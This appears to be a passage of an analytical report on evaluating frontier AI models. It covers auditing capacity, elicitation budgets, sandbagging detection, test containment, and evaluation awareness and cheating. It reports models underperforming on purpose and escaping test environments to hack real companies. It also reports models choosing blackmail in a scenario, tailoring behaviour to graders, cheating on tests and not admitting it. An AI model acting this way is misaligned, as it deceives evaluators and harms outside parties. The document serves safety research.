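The companies could meet the deadline with very different amounts of auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that would hold up even if somebody tried to deceive the auditors. A team of ten auditors at each of the six companies would amount to about five full-time jobs if the teams worked four weeks a year, and 60 if they worked all year. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that nobody had yet set a standard for a rigorous audit, so there is no accepted way to tell which amount is enough.

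Other plans would draw on the same specialists. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. California's AI law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its own system for evaluating models.

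There is disagreement about whether enough qualified people exist. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team. For example, the team can't audit how a company prepares its training data if no auditor understands that process. He also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so an audit also takes up the time of the company's own experts.

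An August 2026 article in Fortune argues instead that technical talent is not lacking, and cites METR as an example of the available expertise. It argues that a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would make independent verification a profession and attract engineers, security researchers and auditors. But it also says that most expertise in frontier model safety is inside the companies that build the models.

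Testers told Axios they had too little time, which supports Fortune's view, because extra staff can't test a model they can't reach. The models missing from METR's chart support Chiodo's view, because they were public and METR still lacked the capacity to measure them all. A law requiring companies to admit auditors could solve the access problem quickly. Training specialists takes years, so in the short run most new auditors would have to come from AI companies or existing evaluators. Each person who leaves a company's red team to become an auditor strengthens outside testing but weakens the company's own, and may end up auditing a former employer.

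## What does it cost to find out the most a model can do?

Even a well-staffed team can only record what a model did under the conditions of the test. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens, needed a tool it didn't have or misunderstood the task. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) described a demonstrated capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. Arguing that a model is unable to do something requires an upper bound. Testers can approach one only through elicitation, which means trying whatever might raise the score until nothing raises it further.

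### From better prompts to retrained models

The main means of elicitation, roughly in order of cost, are:

1. **Prompts.** The tester rewords the instructions or adds examples, which takes a few hours.
2. **Tools and scaffolds.** Engineers give the model a command line, for instance, or software that summarises its earlier work when the record grows too long for it to read at once.
3. **Longer reasoning.** The tester lets the model process more tokens before stopping it, so every run costs more.
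4. **Repeated attempts.** Ten attempts at a task cost about ten times as much as one.
5. **Further training.** The tester trains the model on correct examples of the task. This requires access that outside evaluators often lack, and people who can write the examples.
6. **Versions without refusals.** The developer removes the model's training to refuse, or turns off its filters, so that a low score can't simply reflect good behaviour. The developer then has to contain a model that will attempt anything.

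Even a simple change to the scaffold can raise scores a lot. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit further answers after their first. The share of problems solved rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines.

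On the exam, the gain also depended on whether the scaffold reported wrong answers to the model. Further answers added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. Testers should give the model the feedback a real attacker would get. A hacker learns at once whether an attack has worked, so the results of a cyber test without feedback would understate the model's ability. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait weeks to find out, so the results of a biology test with instant feedback could overstate it.

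McFadyen and colleagues used one general-purpose scaffold throughout and call their results a conservative lower bound. A scaffold built for a particular model and task might improve performance more, but they did not test how much.

### How a larger budget turns "cannot" into "can"

Until late 2025, giving models more tokens in a cyber test mostly added cost, because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that models released from November 2025 on could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

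AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If a developer's policy called for stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate, only the test with 50 million tokens would trigger them.

The budget has a similar effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is less certain, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described the suite in an earlier post. But even a 10-hour horizon would be five times the low-budget estimate.

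When testers limit how many tokens a model can use, the first abilities they miss are those that long tasks require. Across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. AISI estimates the exponent at about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent 5 to 10 times as many tokens. "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network described earlier, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could take over the network.

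McFadyen and colleagues have a rule for judging whether a budget was large enough. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit and convert the difference into a rate of growth:

growth per tenfold increase = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, it is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the test stopped too early. The researchers count growth below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak. On AISI's set of separate cyber tasks, all ten models were still gaining more than that at 50 million tokens.

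Larger token budgets do not raise scores on every benchmark. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Levelling off is the best evidence that a score is near the most the model can do, but only for the scaffold and type of test used. A different scaffold might make the score rise again.

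### One success in many attempts

If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 2%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred.

A small test can easily miss an ability. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones" and, according to AISI, finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made one attempt had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who made three had a 34% chance of seeing only failures.

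Ruling out a rare success takes far more attempts than achieving one. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with *k* attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding. The tester then needs *n* failures in a row, where

*n* / *k* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28

For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is about 2,800 failed runs. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit, and at that price the runs would cost about $28,000 for one task. Partial progress is a cheaper guide. A model that averages 22 of 32 steps is probably close to finishing, whereas one that always stops at the third step probably isn't.

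The formula overstates the benefit of repetition when failures have a common cause. An average success rate of 2% could mean that the model has a 2% chance of solving each task on any attempt, or that it succeeds half the time on 4% of the tasks and never on the rest. A hundred attempts per task would solve about 87% of the tasks in the first case but only 4% in the second. Testers can tell these cases apart by checking whether the successes cluster on a few tasks.

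Models also repeat themselves. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way. Asking a model to try again within a run is therefore a poor substitute for an independent attempt, though these results do not measure how often fresh runs repeat each other.

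The chance *p* also depends on the tokens available in each attempt. Fifteen runs of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 30 million, but if a task needs more than 2 million, all fifteen will fail. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Ten short runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs, though the test had only 12 problems. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the tokens across runs, so testers will increasingly need long runs as well as many runs.

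### Whose budget should a test assume?

The right budget depends on the threat model, since an amateur may have a few hundred dollars to spend and a government may have millions. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets to show what both poorly funded and well-funded people could do.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If cost is proportional to tokens and a 50-million-token run costs $10, a 2-million-token run costs $0.40. In AISI's example, short runs succeed 5% of the time and long runs 30%, so a success costs about $8 with short runs and $33 with long ones. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob would therefore choose many short runs, but someone who wants to break into one well-defended network may have to pay for long ones.

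AISI suggests setting the budget near the point where cost per success is lowest. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but the budget may be too low for an inability argument, because a determined attacker will pay more per success for a valuable target. As the previous section mentioned, an unpublished software flaw can sell for $50,000 or more, enough for 5,000 runs at $10 each.

Attackers can also do better after a model's release than they could on the day of the test. They may find better scaffolds, and the same money buys more tokens as prices fall. If a model stays in use for two years and prices fall by two-thirds each year, the same money will buy nine times as many tokens by the end. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, about 5.4 in its example. At that pace, nine times the tokens would raise the rate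 from 30% to about 47%. A tester can allow for this by running the model now with the budget that attackers are likely to have later.

A developer that hosts its own model can also test it again when better scaffolds appear, and restrict access if necessary. Nobody can recall a model with downloadable weights, and its users can train it further. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous data out of the training data for open protein models was effective, but that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, might undo the effect. Tests of open models therefore need to include the fine-tuning an attacker could do.

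### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging is a harder elicitation problem because the model itself holds the score down. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could selectively underperform when told to, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) recounts. Also in 2024, Meinke and colleagues observed models doing this without an explicit instruction, in scenarios designed to tempt them.

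To test countermeasures, researchers need models whose hidden ability they can verify. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. They could measure a model's ability with the password, then try to recover that ability without it. Hofstätter and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned this into a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the other three odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators. The second team had to identify which ones sandbagged.

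In 160 hours, using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In another 80 hours, with training allowed, they got two of five right. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural.

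Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than identifying the sandbagging models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably show which models were sandbagging. That matters less for a release decision, because the developer needs to know what the model can do after a little training, whatever held it back before. One example is unlikely to have taught the model a whole subject, so most of the improvement must come from ability it already had.

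But the method has limits. It failed when the demonstrations were of other tasks on which the model wasn't sandbagging, and training the model not to refuse also failed. A tester therefore needs a correct example of the dangerous task itself, which may be hard to get for a months-long project and impossible for work beyond any human expert. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own and might resist the training.

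*Below-Chance Blindness* examines a check that takes fewer resources, which neuropsychologists use to detect patients who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and a score of 15 or lower would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A score far below chance suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the small models in the study were told to do badly, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, and the check can miss this kind of underperformance.

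Newer methods change the model's internal activity instead of training it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that finds a pattern of activity that differs between honest and sandbagged answers, then sets it to the level seen in honest ones. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance. If a model scores 30% when locked and 80% when honest, a recovery of 94% brings it to 77%. Changes to the pattern had almost no effect below a threshold, which helps explain why some earlier attempts to steer models failed.

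The method could help when testers have no correct examples of a dangerous task. The pattern Le and colleagues found using grade-school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But the pattern depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging. A tester who suspects a new model of sandbagging won't know the cause, or have a confirmed honest version to compare it with. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also recovers hidden ability, by disabling the parts of the model whose connections change most when it sandbags. Neither method has yet been shown to work on a model that nobody trained or told to underperform.

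### The cost of keeping a model contained

Thorough elicitation produces the most dangerous version of a model that its developer can make. TechCrunch's *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk* explains that companies often run cyber tests on unreleased models with the usual safeguards off, so the security of the test environment is crucial.

In 2026, several models got beyond those environments. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing. OpenAI reports that in one routine cyber evaluation, government testers at AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

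OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. At that rate, a $10 test run would cost $12 with monitoring, and the extra $2 is little to pay for catching an escape.

The delays were a greater burden. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and in mid-August a significant number of other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A developer learns nothing new about what its strongest models can do while their evaluation is paused.

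Developers have to remove refusals, but they may be able to avoid some of this conflict by leaving monitoring on, because an external monitor doesn't lower the score unless it stops the run. Gioino notes that Anthropic's models were running without the safety monitoring of their public versions when they hacked the three companies.

It is harder to make a test realistic while keeping the model contained. Real attackers can look things up and download tools online, so a model in a sealed environment may do worse than it would when used by an attacker. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI companies and security firms are debating whether to connect test environments to the internet, after a generation of keeping them isolated. Connecting them would make tests more realistic but put real organisations at risk. If testers keep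 the environment sealed, a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability.

### Do falling prices make up for longer tasks?

At today's prices, computing is cheap for short tasks. Running each of AISI's 71 separate cyber tasks five times at $10 a run costs about $3,600. But if the length of tasks models can finish keeps growing tenfold a year, as in the trend Kinniment and colleagues extended, each run at the frontier will need 5 to 10 times as many tokens every year. The price per token would have to fall just as fast to keep the cost per run constant.

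The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's prices for a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones":

| Model | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.5 on this network, where open models trail closed ones by about seven months. The price of that level of performance therefore roughly halved in seven months. That is a drop of about a factor of three per year, which is too slow to offset the extra tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro is about 70 times cheaper than Opus, so prices could be falling much faster, but only if it performs comparably.

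These savings help attackers more than evaluators, because an attacker can switch to any model that is good enough, while an evaluator has to test the newest one, whatever its price. Opus 4.6, for example, cost as much to run as Opus 4.5. Newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues found on four of six benchmarks, and this offsets part of the increase.

The cost of testing rises with the number of attempts. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week requires billions of tokens. At Opus prices, even a billion-token run costs $850. Five runs on each of 50 such tasks would cost about $210,000, and a hundred runs on each would cost $4.25 million. A large developer could pay that amount for a major model, but it would be half of METR's 2025 operating budget.

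Testers can save money by spending more on some tasks than on others. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running tasks whose results are uncertain and stops the others early. AISI is also working on ways to forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs. Such forecasts should work best where success rises smoothly with the budget. On "The Last Ones", the rate of complete takeovers stays at zero until 30 million tokens, so a forecast from shorter runs would have to rely on how many of the 32 steps the model had finished.

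## Do tests still count if the model recognises them or cheats?

A generous budget shows what a model can do only if the model does the intended task as it would for a real user. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in use, or hold back some of its ability, as the sandbagging models did. A model that cheats may get a high score without having the skill. Recognition mostly distorts propensity tests, while cheating mostly distorts capability tests.

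A model can also recognise a test and cheat on it in the same run. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test from its unusually specific questions and decrypted the answers. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues point out in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) that the model got around the test with the same research skill the test was meant to measure. A correct answer from such a run is evidence of some skill, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the answer in the ordinary way.

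### How often do models recognise a test?

In 2025, *LLMs Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. But a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it while it works, so developers now also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test.

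The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. How often this reasoning shows evaluation awareness depends heavily on the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks based on the work of OpenAI's staff, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work, which several models had done, was 0.76%. Apollo Research tested Astra in six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage, and Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

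Anthropic's models show a similar rise. Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. The increase can be sudden, too. In one set of AISI tests, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test 21.3% of the time and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, never did, according to figures quoted in *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*

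A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. To detect this, researchers examine the model's internal activity, for example with a second model that translates the activity into words. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

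For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter definition. An AI judge looked for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how recognition changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap, because the 43% alone doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse in audits than in use. Anthropic's measures of awareness are also imperfect. In tests of the earlier Mythos Preview, two of its internal measures agreed only weakly with each other.

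### Where does the awareness come from?

Training on safety tests is at most part of the reason models learn about them. In a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked at a stretch of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3's general abilities. The training included no alignment tests, yet the share of such tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

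The model also reasoned more and more about how a task might be graded, rewarded or monitored, even in settings where its reasoning did not get longer overall. The researchers call this metagaming. A model that works out what the grader checks can tailor its answers to those checks. The researchers suggest that metagaming may be broadly useful for earning rewards, in which case more reinforcement learning would tend to produce more of it.

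Later alignment training had mixed effects. Metagaming barely fell in a test with an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform. In a third test, where the model was under pressure to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the third test learned better reasons for behaving well or just stopped writing down its old ones.

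Newer models show signs of the same process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes significant awareness of tests and grading, some of it unstated. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised the document, puts hidden awareness of grading at about 24%. That figure covers training episodes in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, so it isn't a general rate.

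### What happens when researchers suppress it?

If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should make it misbehave more. Anthropic has tried this on several models. Its researchers compare a model's internal activity on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a test and an ordinary conversation, to find a pattern associated with being tested. They then weaken that pattern during an audit.

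| Model | Misbehaviour in a normal audit | With awareness suppressed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12% | about 18% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 8% | 17.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.3 |

*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* takes these figures from Anthropic's system cards. They show why comparisons between models need care. In the normal audit, Opus 4.6 misbehaved a third less often than Opus 4.5. When the models' awareness of being tested was suppressed, they misbehaved almost equally often, so much of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the audit.

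The increases were smaller for the next two models, but the kind of misbehaviour also matters. In the earlier models, most of the increase came from cooperating with harmful requests. In Opus 4.7, the largest increase was in unrequested deception, such as making up data or claiming to be human, although the rate stayed below 2%. Anthropic called this moderately concerning because some of the model's honesty may depend on test-like conditions.

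The true effect could be larger than the table suggests, because suppression did not always remove the signs of recognition. In one very unrealistic setting, it reduced them in Opus 4.6 only from 98% to 62%. The true effect could also be smaller, because interfering with a model's internal activity may disturb the model in other ways.

Another approach is to change what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The researchers then measured

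grader gap = share using the style when graders reward it − share using it when graders reward the opposite

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the company's leaders.

The gap tended to grow over o3's reinforcement learning. More importantly for safety tests, a version of o3 from late in that training was much more honest when it believed graders rewarded honesty than when it believed they rewarded finishing the task. An early version changed much less. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model before and after training it to exploit graders, and the gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The o3 result shows that good scores on an honesty test can depend on what the model thinks the test rewards, but not how today's products behave, because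 the o3 versions had no safety training.

A much simpler experiment suggests this matters for a current model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Even so, the drop for Fable 5.2 is larger than any change in the table of suppression results.

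### How much misbehaviour can recognition hide?

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of test runs, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *u* when it doesn't. The test will then show

observed rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of the test runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If its successor recognises 95% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is 0.5%. The developer would report a tenfold improvement, though both models would misbehave equally often in real use.

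The formula can also show when recognition is an unlikely explanation for a low rate. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, according to OpenAI. If Astra were as bad as Sol whenever it didn't recognise the test, it would have to recognise more than 99% of runs to get such a low rate. Across the six scenarios, it said it was being tested at about half that rate or less. So either Astra is better on this task, or it recognised nearly every run and often didn't say so. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. That conclusion is fair for Astra in general, but the comparison with Sol on this one task is harder to dismiss.

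### Recognition can also make behaviour worse

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, so testers can't treat a test result as the minimum level of misbehaviour and add a safety margin. In *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied Gemini in invented scenarios. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts that Gemini's behaviour depended on what it thought the scenario was for, and that it took more unethical actions when it thought it was solving a puzzle or doing a security exercise. In one run, it called the scenario "a classic puzzle setup" and decided that the solution was blackmail.

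Such a result can overstate the danger, since a model that blackmails a character in a puzzle might never blackmail a real person. But a model can also mistake a real situation for a puzzle. When Claude agents attacked real organisations during cyber tests in 2026, they sometimes appeared to think they were in a partly simulated environment and that the people they were attacking were simulated too. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that a consistent tendency to cause serious harm because of unreasonable beliefs should count as an alignment failure, even if the model sincerely holds them. This definition is more useful for safety, because the victim is equally harmed whether or not the model's belief is sincere. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1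 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents.

AISI had the same difficulty with Astra. It gave the model hard security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into a shared software project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, these runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. OpenAI reports that AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

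### Which conclusions survive?

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect of context directly. Their "evaluation differential" is

ED = rate in test-like settings − rate in settings like real use

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and other evidence suggests an ED of −20 percentage points. The rate in real use would then be 5 − (−20) = 25%. A developer who had promised to keep the rate below 10% would appear to have passed easily but would have failed.

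Repeating the same test can't reveal this problem. The researchers prove that two models can have the same average score but very different EDs, so a tester has to vary the context and compare the results. If a task exists only as a test, there may be no real-world use to compare it with.

A model's recognising a test weakens evidence of danger less than evidence of safety, which a developer needs to release the model. If a model has broken into a practice network, it can break into that network, whether or not it recognised the exercise. Estimates of how often a model does something are less reliable, and claims that it rarely deceives people are the least reliable, because a model would have most reason to suppress deception in a test.

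### When the model cheats

Success on a test may not show ability, because the model may have cheated. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In the capture-the-flag computer security exercises that the post examines closely, every model tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted it to.

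Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Evaluators can't use that run to judge the model's ability to solve the task, but they can learn quite a lot from it about what the model might do when stuck.

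AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. It concludes that training methods matter a great deal, which leaves room for improvement. OpenAI tested for cheating by placing a second, forbidden target near some extremely hard security problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Sol did so even though the possibility of a trap sometimes came up in its reasoning, another sign that suspicion doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Astra's result is encouraging but narrow, since Astra did carry out attacks in AISI's simulation.

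Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. METR's wide range of estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned earlier, came from scoring these runs in three different ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

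The first and last figures are from a July 2026 article in eWeek, and the middle one is from METR (2026). None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

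An inability argument has to allow for the highest plausible figure, and here that figure was beyond the range METR can measure. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The best correction would be to close the shortcut and run the task again, but that takes time, and a persistent model may find another.

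### Can testers hide the test?

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to reduce how often models recognise tests: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested.

Making tests more realistic helps. Anthropic found that internal signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.7 were strongest in fully simulated audits, much weaker when the model worked in a real computing environment, and slightly weaker again in real use inside the company. But realistic tests get harder to build as models improve, because a more capable model can spot smaller mistakes. Astra, for example, sometimes correctly pointed out errors in AISI's simulation. Giving the model real tools avoids some of those errors, but it creates the containment problems described in the previous section.

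Testers can also build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step, then had two models, Astra and Sol, redo that step while an AI simulated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference that chance would almost never produce. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

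To check the realism, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each simulated run with the original and pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. But Sol is an older model than Astra, which may notice differences that Sol misses. The method also replays only one step of ordinary office work. Few such tasks give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so testers still need invented scenarios for the worst dangers. But recordings of real work become more plentiful as more people use AI, and this remedy should hold up better than scenarios written from scratch.

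Developers could also remove descriptions of tests and monitoring from the text that models train on. Cam (2026) argues in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that this is technically feasible and would make metagaming less useful, but admits that the case still rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how a particular training method reinforces behaviour, and filtering could remove that sort of knowledge. But o3's awareness grew during reinforcement learning that included no alignment tests, so filtering probably wouldn't remove the incentive to guess what a grader wants. A capable model may also infer from an implausible scenario that it is being tested, even if it has never read about a similar test.

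Evaluators who suppress a model's awareness of being tested inside the model itself don't need to disguise the test perfectly. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which most outside evaluators don't have, and it leaves some awareness behind. The remaining awareness is harder to measure when models stop saying that they recognise the test.

Training a model not to mention tests would be the worst solution. OpenAI warns that penalising such reasoning, or the internal signs of it, may only teach the model to avoid detection. The chain of thought would mention tests less often, and testers would lose the easiest way to measure how often the model recognises them. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, as Willison (2025) noted, because the model openly recognised the
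scenarios as tests and the company didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour. If the model hadn't mentioned being tested, Anthropic might have published them.

### Can reviewers catch the cheating?

The main defence against cheating is to read the transcripts. AISI does this by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, with help from an AI monitor that it tested on known examples. AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published results, but acknowledges that it can't guarantee there was none, since its reviewers could have missed some.

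Asking models whether they cheated doesn't reliably reveal cheating. When AISI asked, models didn't consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought often contained no reasoning about the forbidden action, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

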